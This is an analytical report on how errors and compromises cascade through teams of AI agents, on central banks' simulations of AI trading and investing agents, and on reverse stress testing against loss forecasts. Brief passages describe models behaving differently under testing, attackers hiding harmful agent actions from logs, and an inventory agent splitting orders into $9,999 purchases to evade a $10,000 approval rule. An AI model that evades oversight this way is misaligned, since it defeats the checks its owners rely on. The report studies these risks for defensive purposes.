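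Inside the smaller box, every team fails, whatever its shape. If q is at least 0.2 but c is below 0.5, much of the outcome depends on the shape: 47% of the chains fail, 65% of the stars, and all the stars with discussion. A developer whose workers share most of their errors should therefore make each worker harder to convince, or mix models, before changing the team's shape. As in the Colorado study, the analyst's choice of ranges affects the percentages but not the tipping values.

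In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) simulated some of the conditions under which an error spreads through a team of agents. They varied the acceptance rate and the number of links per agent across 21,000 runs with 32 agents, and recorded an outbreak when at least seven agents had adopted the error. At an acceptance rate of one in three, raising the number of links per agent from 16 to 30 increased the share of runs with an outbreak from 4.6% to 19.6%. At two in three, the same change increased it from 26.6% to 58.4%.

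These figures assume that each extra link carries as many messages as each existing one. If each agent instead divides a fixed number of messages among its neighbours, the threshold at which errors begin to grow no longer depends on the number of links. An analyst should find out which assumption fits the team, or add the choice between them to the map as a fourth uncertainty.

Niu and colleagues also point out that agents need links to compare answers. If each agent is right 65% of the time, a majority vote needs 17 independent opinions to be right 90% of the time, so each agent needs at least 16 neighbours. But this calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent. If agents often make the same mistakes, extra links improve accuracy less but still spread false claims.

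### What reruns can measure

Developers usually set the network shape or can read it from the message logs. They can estimate q by repeatedly giving a worker false claims and counting how often it accepts them. If the true value is 0.15, 400 independent trials will normally give an estimate within about 3.5 percentage points, close enough to distinguish it from 0.10 or 0.19. REPA requires similar effort, since Yu and colleagues found that about 100 measurements per agent gave reasonably stable estimates.

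Niu and colleagues ran a small test of this kind with six copies of grok-4.3 and 36 invented tasks. One copy held a false claim and had two, four or five neighbours. It convinced an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 of them respectively, or about one in three each time. In this test, at least, q did not depend on the number of links, so an analyst could measure it once and then vary the network in a simulation.

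An average of one in three is consistent with different values of c. The copies may all accept the claim on the same third of the tasks, or each copy may decide independently on every task. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to give the same claim to several copies and record how often they accept it together. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proposes estimating the correlation between each pair of agents and averaging over many tasks. In the five-worker formula, that correlation equals c.

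The trials need many different claims, because copies can fail together even if each makes its own random choice. Suppose each worker's probability of accepting a false claim is 0.35 for half of the claims and 0.05 for the other half. The average q is 0.2, and the formula for independent workers gives a failure rate of 0.7%. The true rate is 2.7%, because nearly all the failures come from the more convincing claims. The correlation between two workers is 0.14, and the formula with c gives 3.4%. Since the correlation between pairs does not determine how often four workers fail together, it is better to count joint acceptances directly where the budget allows.

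Using models from different companies only modestly reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often. After allowing for accuracy, agreement between models from the same company was only about 2 percentage points higher on these questions and 7 points higher on another set.

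Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to choose which models to combine. They had 38 models answer each question five times and measured how far shared wrong answers exceeded chance. They also used a file-compression program to compare patterns in the models' writing on unrelated topics. The pairs whose writing differed most still shared more wrong answers than expected by chance, but the excess was about half that of the pairs whose writing differed least. A developer could use this comparison to shortlist models, then measure their joint errors on the team's own tasks.

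Measurements of single agents can also bound a team's reliability. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) combined separate evidence on three copies of a hazard-identifying agent to get a range for the team's reliability, which agreed in order of magnitude with a range based on the copies' actual votes. Voting protected the team against its weakest copy but did not clearly outperform its best one.

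A loss forecast would need estimates of how often a central agent will make a false claim in real use and how convincing its claims will be, but reruns under controlled conditions cannot provide them.

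## Central banks' tests of AI agents in financial markets

A developer can rerun a team of agents because it controls all of them, but a firm in a financial market controls only its own agents and does not know how its competitors' will react to the same news. Every agent may follow its instructions and still help cause a crash, much as the banks in the ECB's exercise made rescue plans that would fail if every bank used them. Central banks have started to study this risk by simulating markets in which AI agents trade or invest. In Britain, Parliament has also pressed the Bank of England to include AI in its stress tests.

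### How similar agents deepen a sell-off

Investors herd when they make the same trades at the same time, because they respond to the same signal or follow each other. Suppose ten agents hold equal amounts of a stock, and each sells everything once the price has fallen by a set limit. Bad news lowers the price by 3%, and each agent's sale lowers it by another 1% of its starting value. If all ten agents have a limit of 3%, they all sell, and the total fall is 13%. If their limits are 3%, 5%, 7% and so on up to 21%, only one agent sells, and the fall stops at 4%.

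| Limits of the ten agents | Total fall after a 3% shock | Smallest shock that makes all ten sell |
|---|---|---|
| All at 3% | 13% | 3% |
| 3%, 4%, 5% … 12% | 13% | 3% |
| 3%, 5%, 7% … 21% | 4% | 12% |

The agents in the middle row have different limits, but each sale lowers the price enough to trigger the next one. Sales spread from agent to agent unless the gaps between the limits are larger than the fall that one sale causes.

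Simple programs in markets already behave like this. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) mentions recent swings in South Korean shares, where funds that invest borrowed money worsened price falls by rebalancing their holdings.

The last column of the table is the result of a reverse stress test, which a supervisor can calculate only by knowing every agent's limit. A rule-based program's limit is written in its code, but someone has to run a language model many times to find out when it sells.

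### Investors deciding whether to leave a fund

In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of AI program as investors in a mutual fund. The ECB published the study in its Research Bulletin, but the views are the researchers' own. Each program decides independently whether to redeem its shares or stay invested. Redeeming brings a small but certain return, while staying can pay more but may return nothing if the fund defaults.

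The choice is hardest when the economy is neither strong nor weak. Suppose a score from 0 to 100 describes economic conditions, and the fund fails if the score is below 40 + 40n, where n is the share of investors who redeem. Below 40, the fund fails even if no one redeems. Above 80, it survives even if everyone does. Between those scores, the outcome depends on how many redeem. At 60, for example, the fund survives if no more than half redeem, so an investor should stay if it expects the others to stay, and redeem if it expects a run. These numbers are invented, but the simulated fund has the same three ranges.

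Some of the investors were Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error and represent the self-learning systems used in algorithmic trading. They coordinated so closely that all of them redeemed, even when the economy was strong and they had no reason to.

Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. After each round, a Q-learning program changes its estimate Q of an action's value to

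Q + α(r − Q),

where r is the payoff it has just received and α sets how fast it learns. Suppose redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 2 in four rounds out of five and nothing in the fifth. Staying is the better choice, because it pays 1.6 on average. But if α is 0.5, a single default lowers the estimate for staying from 1.6 to 0.8. That is less than 1, so the program starts to redeem and no longer experiences the good rounds that would correct its estimate. Such programs do occasionally try the action they rate lower, and one good round would raise the estimate to 1.4, but training usually makes these trials rarer over time.

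The mistake can also spread in the fund, because every investor that learns to redeem makes failure more likely for those that stay. Other researchers have found that pricing algorithms can learn to collude, which benefits the algorithms' owners, but coordination in the fund left all the investors worse off.

The other investors were language models, which reasoned from a description of the situation. They never redeemed when the economy was strong. When the economy was in the middle range, identical models with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do, so some redeemed and others stayed. To find out why, Anand and colleagues had a language model classify the beliefs in the investors' written reasoning. The better the economy, the more investors expected the others to stay.

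This result counts against the simplest version of the herding worry, that copies of one model always act alike. Suppose each of ten investors has a 30% chance of redeeming at a score of 60, and the fund fails if more than half redeem. The fund fails in about 5% of cases if they decide independently and in 30% if they always act alike. With a hundred independent investors, it would almost never fail, but it would almost always fail if each had a 70% chance of redeeming. For a fund with many investors, a common influence on all of them is therefore a greater threat than erratic individual decisions.

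Anand and colleagues found one such influence when they gave each language model its own, slightly inaccurate information about the economy. The models' beliefs became more similar and they took the same action, while the Q-learning programs did not respond to the information. Anand and colleagues present this kind of information as a possible remedy for the language models' unpredictability, but it makes the models easier to predict by making them herd. In the economic theory behind the experiment, it creates a cut-off, below which nearly all investors redeem and above which nearly all stay. Close to the cut-off, slightly worse news could make nearly all of them leave.

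### Project Logos

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, launched a related simulation in June 2026 with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) simulates a financial market in which some asset managers follow fixed rules and others run on language models. The partners want to see how the language models interpret information, divide money between investments and respond to constraints over time, and which conditions make the managers' decisions more or less alike.

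If the rule-based managers herd as much as the language models do under the same conditions, the cause is probably the market or the information they share. If only the language models herd, supervisors have a reason to examine the models themselves.

The project is meant to give central banks a reusable simulation and practical knowledge of how such agents behave. The project page, last updated on 4 June, lists it as ongoing and reports no results.

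### Parliament asks for an AI stress test

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the whole financial system. Jonathan Hall, an external member, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, but he named herding as a possible future risk (Les Commons, MNI, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

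In January 2026 the Treasury Committee accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach. It recommended that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation on 1 April. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, agreed that stress tests were valuable for understanding AI, but did not promise a separate test for it. She wrote that the Bank was working out a range of ways AI could affect the economy and markets, so that its existing stress tests would cover them. The Bank was also adding AI scenarios to its tests of cyber defences, and working with foreign partners on simulations to study when trading agents herd.

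In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warned that this could change quickly. She argued that supervisors should ask whether the financial system can observe and contain agents' behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly. She suggested that developers might build public policy goals into agents' objectives, and that markets might need a way to stop trading if faulty models cause a crash.

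In the sell-off example, suppose the exchange halts trading when the price has fallen by 7%. If all ten agents have a limit of 3%, the halt comes after four sales. The other six agents will still sell when trading resumes, unless somebody changes their instructions during the halt. A halt therefore helps only if people can use that time. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) from February, which cover discussions with industry and outside experts, record a related concern that agents may shorten decision times so much that firms struggle to use their existing kill switches and procedures for involving senior staff.

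In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg article, reported that officials were discussing AI as a topic for the next system-wide exploratory scenario, though the Bank had not yet chosen one. In these exercises, financial firms describe how they would respond to a common shock, learn what the others would do, and respond again. The ECB's test had no second round. The Bank's current exercise, the second of its kind, covers private markets and ends in 2027. Its scenario includes a fall in the value of AI companies but does not test AI agents.

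An exercise on agents would also need a different method. A bank can ask its traders how they would respond to a shock, but it would have to run its agents on the scenario because it cannot rely on a language model's description of what the model would do.

### How much freedom firms give their agents

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey by the Bank and the FCA of firms' use of AI. Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026) reports that 86% of firms used AI, but few used it for autonomous trading. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article based on Financial Times reporting, 80% of the firms surveyed had deployed agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades within a year. Only about 100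 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and the firms described their own practices.

The survey also found that firms depend on the same suppliers. Outside companies provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and three suppliers accounted for 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth. An error in one supplier's model could therefore affect many firms even if none of them lets an agent trade.

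The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) from June describe two ways problems could spread across firms. An outage at a supplier could affect many firms within minutes, and everyone would notice. Correlated errors could spread much more slowly and might become visible only when someone compares several firms. For example, a lender whose model slightly underestimates the risk of certain loans may see nothing unusual in its own records, but a supervisor with data from twenty lenders could see that they all make the same mistake.

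By November 2026, Hall's public warnings were more pointed than a year earlier. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that he said autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten liquidity, the ability to trade without moving prices much. Agents would not need to exchange messages to collude. The Chinese article describes a Wharton School simulation in which trading programs gradually arrived at manipulated prices just by reacting to each other.

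At its meeting a week after Hall's warning, the FPC judged that firms still made limited use of agents in functions critical to the financial system, but that safeguards had to keep pace as agents gained authority. It warned that agents could produce "destabilising collective outcomes" even if each did what its owner intended. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published with the record of the meeting, adds that recent incidents have shown how difficult it is to control agents, whether alone or in groups.

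The FPC also discussed agents that manage money for consumers. If many savers' agents respond similarly to news about a bank or to a better interest rate elsewhere, they could move deposits faster than people do and leave the bank less time to react. This scenario resembles the fund experiment, and Anand and colleagues say their framework also applies to bank runs.

### Attacks and outages in the 2027 test

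The Bank has scheduled one stress test with a scenario about advanced AI, the 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test examines how firms and the wider sector respond to disruption and restore services such as payments. In the survey, 88% of firms expected the hacking and cyber-defence abilities of the most capable models to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over two years. A separate exercise in December 2026 rehearses how the authorities would coordinate during several AI-related incidents at once.

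These plans only partly meet the Treasury Committee's request. The committee wanted firms to prepare for market shocks driven by AI, but the 2027 test is about disrupted services. A bank that can restore its payment systems within hours could still have AI agents that sell at the same time as everyone else's.

| Exercise | Direction | What it produces | Loss figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues' fund experiment | Forward, repeated for many economic conditions | Share of investors who redeem | None |
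| Project Logos | Exploratory | Conditions that make decisions more or less alike | None announced |
| The Bank's AI scenario analysis | Exploratory | Range of plausible effects on the economy and markets | None announced |
| System-wide exercise on private markets | Forward, with repeated reactions | Effects on the supply of credit | At most a loss conditional on the scenario |
| 2027 operational resilience test | Forward | Firms' ability to respond and recover | None announced |
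| December 2026 exercise | Forward | Practice in coordinating a response | None |

The Bank's scenario analysis comes closest to a loss forecast, because Breeden's letter refers to the "range and distribution" of plausible outcomes. None of the exercises is a reverse stress test, although the simulations could be run as one. In the example with ten investors and a score of 60, suppose a regulator tolerates failure in 10% of cases. If the investors act alike in a share c of cases and independently in the rest, as in the earlier five-worker example, the fund's failure rate reaches that limit at c ≈ 0.21. A supervisor could then test whether real models act alike more often than that, without forecasting how often the economy will weaken. Project Logos could support a broader search of this kind, across different mixtures of models, instructions and trading limits.

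### Whether deployed agents would behave the same way

An agent in any of these simulations may behave differently from one that manages real money. In her June speech, Breeden cited evidence that some models behave differently in testing. A model that detects a simulation might trade more cautiously than it would in a real market, so a test that produces no run would be weak evidence of safety. A run would still give supervisors a specific failure to investigate.

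In the fund experiment, a little private information was enough to turn disagreement among the language models into agreement. Deployed agents will also have their firms' own research, a record of past trades and limits on what they may buy. The experiment can't show whether these would make the agents' trades more alike or more varied.

The difference between the Q-learning programs and the language models may not last either. The language models in the experiment did not learn from the fund's defaults. If a firm gave an agent a record of its past losses, or trained it further on trading results, the agent might acquire some of the Q-learning programs' bias against staying invested. The hot stove effect comes from the learning rule rather than a particular model, so it is more likely to carry over to new systems than the share of language models that redeemed at a given score.

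Supervisors have few real cases to check this against, because few firms let agents trade. But they can put agents through the same simulated crash repeatedly, whereas they can't repeat a real crash to test how human traders react. A supervisor could ask firms to submit the agents they use, with their instructions, tools and limits, and run them together in a simulated market. Firms would want to keep their strategies secret, though, and the supervisor would have to repeat the test whenever a supplier changed the model.

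In November the FPC called for records of which consumer agent acted, on whose behalf and with what permissions, so that firms can assign responsibility and contain failures. Once agents trade, similar records would let supervisors check how well the simulations predicted the agents' behaviour, by comparing real reactions to a sudden price fall with the simulated ones.

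## Arguments over what cascade models of AI agents can tell us

None of the central banks' exercises on AI agents is presented as a loss forecast. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) start from the formula banks use to forecast loan losses, but argue that reverse stress testing suits agents particularly well. Their monograph is preliminary and gives their own views, and they chose its numbers to illustrate the theory.

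### A bank formula applied to agents

A bank's expected loss on a loan is the probability of default, times the share of the debt the bank would lose in a default, times the amount owed. If a borrower owes €100,000, has a 2% chance of defaulting and would still repay 60% after a default, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.4 × €100,000 = €800.

Nagaraj and Lee estimate an agent's expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", the number of accounts, records or systems the action can reach. If each step has probability h of causing harm, the probability of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ, which is 1.2% when h = 0.1% and T = 12. Suppose a harmful action costs €10,000 per account, and the firm has an 80% chance of noticing in time and then a 75% chance of repairing the damage. The firm recovers 60% of the loss on average,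 so €4,000 per account remains. If the agent can reach five accounts, the expected harm is about €240 per 12-step session.

Multiplying averages in this way works only if the three factors are independent. An attacker may change all three at once by making a harmful action more likely, hiding it from the logs and giving the agent access to more accounts. In the monograph's simulation of a customer-service agent, multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true average is $1,775. One session in a thousand loses at least $373,000. Attacks occur in 3% of sessions but account for 98% of the worst 1%.

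Banks hold capital against losses far above the average. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent, because money cannot retrieve leaked data and more human review cannot make up for having no way to reverse a payment. Their method therefore produces a set of acceptable combinations of controls instead of an amount of money. This is a good argument against treating capital as a substitute for prevention, but firms still need to estimate losses in money, since a firm that leaks its customers' data may owe them compensation.

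### Working back from a catastrophe

Nagaraj and Lee favour reverse stress testing because it helps most when analysts cannot list the dangerous scenarios in advance. They consider this normal for agents, whose attackers adapt to the defences they meet.

They combine the two approaches when they ask how many catastrophes a firm should tolerate. In the simulation, even with human review, an irreversible catastrophe, such as a large payment that nobody can reverse, occurs in 0.066% of sessions. At a million sessions a year, that is about 660 catastrophes. A limit of one per thousand sessions would permit 1,000 a year, even though it sounds strict. They conclude that designers should make such actions impossible instead of setting a tolerable rate.

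The figure of 660 has the form of a forecast, a rate multiplied by a volume, but its inputs are invented. The same arithmetic is more useful in reverse. If a firm with a million sessions a year tolerates one catastrophe per decade, the rate must stay below one in ten million sessions. To show from experience, with 95% confidence, that the rate is that low, the firm would need about 30 million sessions without a catastrophe, which would take thirty years. It therefore has a reason to withdraw the agent's permission to make large payments, whatever the true rate is.

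A theorem in the monograph yields a similar tipping value. Suppose a firm wants the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions to stay below $2,500, and each catastrophe costs at least $50,000. If the probability of a catastrophe exceeds 0.05%, catastrophes alone push the average above the limit, because $50,000 × 0.0005/0.01 = $2,500. The worst-case probability in the simulation is 0.59%, so the firm needs a preventive control.

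This result depends on the assumption that reviewers can never stop an irreversible action in time. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that this assumption has to be justified for each system. In their first simulation, reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they examine. If reviewers can act in time, they would have to stop about 98% of catastrophes to meet the limit under the theorem's simulated losses. That is demanding, but a firm could test whether its reviewers achieve it.

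The monograph's search for the causes of failure is narrower than a reader would expect from its argument. Nagaraj and Lee take one set of controls and make the attacks worse in five ways, one at a time. They also test a single combination, a moderate increase in everything, which exceeds every limit by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3. These are forward tests of hand-picked scenarios. Even a full reverse stress test would only spare the analyst from listing combinations of shocks. Someone would still have to foresee the dangers to decide which shocks the model should contain.

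### The case for stopping at failure conditions

The simplest reason to stop short of forecasting losses with these models is the lack of data. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a fleet's entire history may contain "zero or one" fleet-wide failures. The few recorded totals of failed agents also don't show why the agents failed. If half of a firm's agents fail together, the cause may be a fault in a shared model, an error that spread from one agent, or agents that copied each other. The total could be the same in each case, but a forecast for a different fleet depends on which of these happened. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend assuming values for these parameters and testing how much the results change. They describe their framework as a structural lens rather than a calibrated forecast.

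Agents also change faster than failures accumulate. A supplier's update can alter every factor in the formula at once. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that even rewording a prompt or adding a software tool effectively creates a different agent to test. Agents that learn from experience change without any update, and Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* that this complicates the usual methods of validation. If a fleet fails once a year on average and the supplier replaces its model every six months, about 61% of the versions will be replaced without a single failure. A forecaster could pool data from several versions, but only by assuming that they fail at similar rates.

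Finally, developers can design many safeguards without knowing what a failure would cost. In the monograph's cascade model, each agent has links to c others on average, and a compromise passes along each link with probability q. Large outbreaks become possible in a big fleet when cq exceeds 1. At cq = 2, a large outbreak reaches about 80% of the agents. Three kinds of safeguard follow from this:

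| Safeguard | Effect when cq = 2 |
|---|---|
| Limit on connections: four isolated groups | An outbreak that starts in one place reaches at most about 20% of the fleet |
| Diversity rule: mixed models, so that an attack passes half as often | cq falls to 1, the threshold for large outbreaks |
| Stop mechanism | Stopping after three rounds leaves about 15 compromised agents on average, and after five rounds about 63 |

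The first safeguard fails against an attacker who can start an outbreak in every group. All three also reduce productivity; isolated groups, for example, cannot share useful work. A firm can find the threshold without a loss estimate, but it cannot decide from the threshold alone how much productivity to give up. The argument is therefore most convincing for safeguards that reduce productivity only slightly and for harms that a firm would not accept for any benefit.

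### Objections to the limited role

A search can find only failures that the model can represent, so an empty result may be falsely reassuring. Suppose an analyst models only the passwords and tools that agents share, finds cq = 0.8, and concludes that outbreaks will stay small. A compromised agent can also send messages that persuade other agents to act, which Nagaraj and Lee add as a second set of links. If each compromised agent persuades 0.4 others on average, the total rises to 1.2 and a large outbreak reaches 31% of the fleet. Adding the two numbers assumes that a persuaded agent spreads the compromise in both ways. If it can only pass on the message, the larger number, 0.8, determines whether a large outbreak is possible, and the fleet stays below the threshold of 1.

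Defenders of the limited role can correctly answer that a loss forecast from the same incomplete model would be wrong too, but this does not help the analyst find the omission. Reid and colleagues give more practical advice. They warn against treating an absence of observed failures as evidence of safety, and recommend deliberately introducing faults, for instance by adding a malfunctioning agent or cutting a communication channel. They also advise moving in stages from simulation to an isolated test system, a small pilot, and then full deployment with monitoring, and investigating any result that contradicts the previous stage.

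Nagaraj and Lee propose comparing a detailed model of the fleet with a simple statistical model fitted to incident records. A persistent gap between the two suggests that something is missing. In their simulated test, a hidden factor cut the share of variation explained by the simple model from 95% to 53%. But the method needs incident records, which are scarce. Until there are enough of them, a firm should not certify a system as safe because a search found no failures.

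Another objection is that a list of failures without probabilities doesn't show which to fix first. A company that has found forty ways to fail but can fix only five has to choose. It can rank them by plausibility, although this brings some probability back in, as it did for the bank networks. REPA, the error-propagation model, ranked conditions well but predicted the size of the changes poorly. Reid and colleagues suggest asking how far the harm would reach, how fast it would develop, whether anyone could reverse it and whether it would trigger other failures.

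A break-even calculation can also help. If a safeguard costs €50,000 a year and prevents a failure that would cost €5 million, it pays for itself when the annual chance of that failure is at least 1%. For a €250,000 failure, the break-even chance is 20%. A manager only has to judge whether each failure is more or less likely than its break-even chance. But if informed guesses about the first failure range from 0.1% to 10%, the calculation does not show whether the safeguard is worth its cost, and the company needs a better estimate or another reason to act.

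Reverse stress testing and scenario discovery are less able to replace loss forecasts when insurers and regulators need amounts. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 firms a policy that pays up to €1 million if their agents fail, and each firm has a 1% chance of a full claim each year. The expected cost is €10 million a year, whether the firms fail independently or all together. If they all depend on one model and fail together, the insurer pays €1 billion in a single year. It can calculate this maximum from the policy limits without a forecast. A regulator can likewise require enough capital to survive a fixed scenario, as clearing-house rules do for the default of two large members. But the insurer cannot set a premium without at least assuming a probability. It could exclude failures of shared models, much as insurers stopped covering terrorism after 2001. The remaining risk would be easier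 to price, but the firms or the government would have to bear the excluded risk.

The strongest objection is that researchers can run agents, unlike banks, through the same crisis thousands of times. Nagaraj and Lee describe an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), who gave language models a herding test originally designed for financial professionals. The models ignored their own information and followed the crowd in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the humans. When instructed to maximise profit, the models began to follow the crowd where doing so was profitable.

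Such a rate therefore describes a model together with its instructions, but it is still a measurement. Similar experiments could test one of the monograph's surprising claims. Nagaraj and Lee prove that agents can fail together even if each runs on a different model and no common fault affects them, as long as they rely on each other more under stress. They concede that nobody has tested this condition, and suggest repeating the herding experiment while giving the agents less time or conflicting information. Researchers could use Project Logos, the central banks' market simulation, to study whether stress makes agents' decisions more alike.

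Reruns still do not show how often a situation arises in real use. Reid and colleagues propose multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for differences between the simulated setting and the real one. The factor should be larger when the simulation is less trustworthy. With a simulated rate of 0.5% and a factor of 4, a firm would plan for 2%. Because the factor rests on judgement, the 2% is a cautious planning figure, not a measured rate. Reruns can still supply one part of a loss forecast, and a firm with reliable data on the other parts has no reason to produce only a ranking.

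### Three frameworks for finding what can go wrong

Three recent frameworks could help cascade modelers think of mechanisms they would otherwise leave out, though each has a different purpose.

The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, written with support from the Australian government, is meant for organisations that control all their agents. It describes six failure modes. Agents can pass on errors, misunderstand each other, share the weaknesses of a common model, conform to a mistaken majority, misjudge what other agents know or intend, and pursue conflicting goals. In one example, an inventory agent orders more stock to avoid shortages while a cash-flow agent delays the orders to save money. When the cash-flow agent demands approval for purchases above $10,000, the inventory agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The report suggests tests and measurements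 for each failure mode, but leaves each organisation to decide how severe the resulting risks are and how to treat them.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) examines how interacting AI agents could harm society as a whole. It collects examples from earlier studies and constructs two scenarios. In one, trading agents in an electricity network herd or quietly collude. In the other, a form of social scoring emerges from agents' interactions in a welfare system. The paper also classifies the risks and presents Agentology, a graphical language for drawing how agents affect each other. An analyst could use these diagrams to decide which links to include in a cascade model.

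The Gradient Institute's follow-up, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, sorts risks by who governs the agents. One organisation may control them all, several may deploy agents under agreed rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. For each risk, the report identifies possible controls and who could apply them, or describes the gap if nobody could. This matters for the safeguards discussed above because a company can isolate groups of its own agents but cannot impose a diversity rule on its competitors.

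| Framework | What it produces | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Reid and colleagues | Six failure modes with tests for each | Published experiments and hypothetical business cases |
| Darius and colleagues | Classification of society-wide risks and a diagram language | Earlier studies and two constructed scenarios |
| *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* | Map of risks, controls and who can act | Risks selected by the weight of current evidence, with advice from industry |

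In July 2025 Reid and colleagues wrote that little data existed on real failures of agent systems and that they had not yet seen a spectacular public failure in deployment. Darius and colleagues call their work exploratory. The 2026 follow-up had more evidence to draw on but still reports gaps in the research on failure modes. Choosing risks from the literature is a reasonable way to start, but it doesn't check those risks against real failures.

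Researchers could make that check by collecting incidents from after a framework was published and asking people who did not write it to classify them. Coverage, the measure from scenario discovery, would be the share of incidents that fit one of the framework's categories. Vague categories make high coverage easy, so the researchers should also ask whether the recommended tests would have revealed each failure beforehand. The recent incidents that the Bank of England mentioned in November 2026 suggest that researchers are starting to have cases to use.

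### When a loss forecast is justified

Suppose a company uses a team of agents to check and pay 50,000 supplier invoices a month, and logs every wrong payment and its final cost. Last month the agents made 40 wrong payments at an average cost of €300, so the simplest forecast for next month is €12,000. If the errors were independent, the data are consistent with an expected number of about 29 to 54 wrong payments a month, or €8,600 to €16,300 at the same average cost, a range a manager can budget with.

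The forecast needs enough independent failures, not just enough failures in total. If the 40 wrong payments came from four cascades of ten payments each, the company has seen only four independent events. The expected number of wrong payments could be anywhere from about 11 to 102, and the cost from €3,300 to €31,000. The log must therefore record which errors had a common origin.

The cost of a single failure also needs an upper limit. One mistaken payment of €5 million would make the forecast worthless, and a year without such a payment is still consistent with a rate of up to three a year. The company can limit the cost by blocking payments above €10,000 unless a person approves them through a separate system. It can do this without a forecast, and doing so makes the forecast far more reliable.

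The invoices and the agents must also stay much the same. After a new model release or a change of prompt, the company can run the old and new versions on the same past invoices and compare their error rates. Before it relies on its forecasts for anything important, it should also compare them with the losses in later months.

Experiments can help estimate the cost of a failure before a real one happens. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical factory where one agent misreads a number in a sales forecast, and the others respond by buying materials, scheduling overtime and booking trucks. They propose inserting the misread number into an isolated copy of the system and adding up the unnecessary spending. The company would still need its logs to learn how often agents misread such numbers.

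An open population of agents, such as those that thousands of companies and individuals might use to buy, sell and negotiate online, meets almost none of these conditions. Nobody has a complete list of the agents or knows how many run on the same model. Their owners can change them at any time, and the agents react to each other's changes. Two years without a population-wide failure would be consistent with any rate up to 1.5 a year, and nobody could name a maximum cost. Forecasters could still produce a figure, but it would depend mostly on their assumptions. Rerunning the agents would not solve the problem, because no single organisation has all of them.

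An authority could still estimate the losses a given scenario would cause, as in the clearing-house grids. It might assume that every agent built on one supplier's model stops working for a day, then calculate the cost to the firms it knows depend on that supplier. To turn this into a forecast, it would also need a representative sample of the agents, mandatory incident reports, data on several comparable failures, and evidence that failure rates carry over from one model release to the next.

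Some parts of the open population could meet the conditions much earlier. If an online marketplace admits only registered agents, caps every transaction and logs every dispute, its operator could forecast routine losses much like the company with the invoices. The operator still could not forecast the loss from a fault in a model that most of the agents share, because the log would contain few or no such events.
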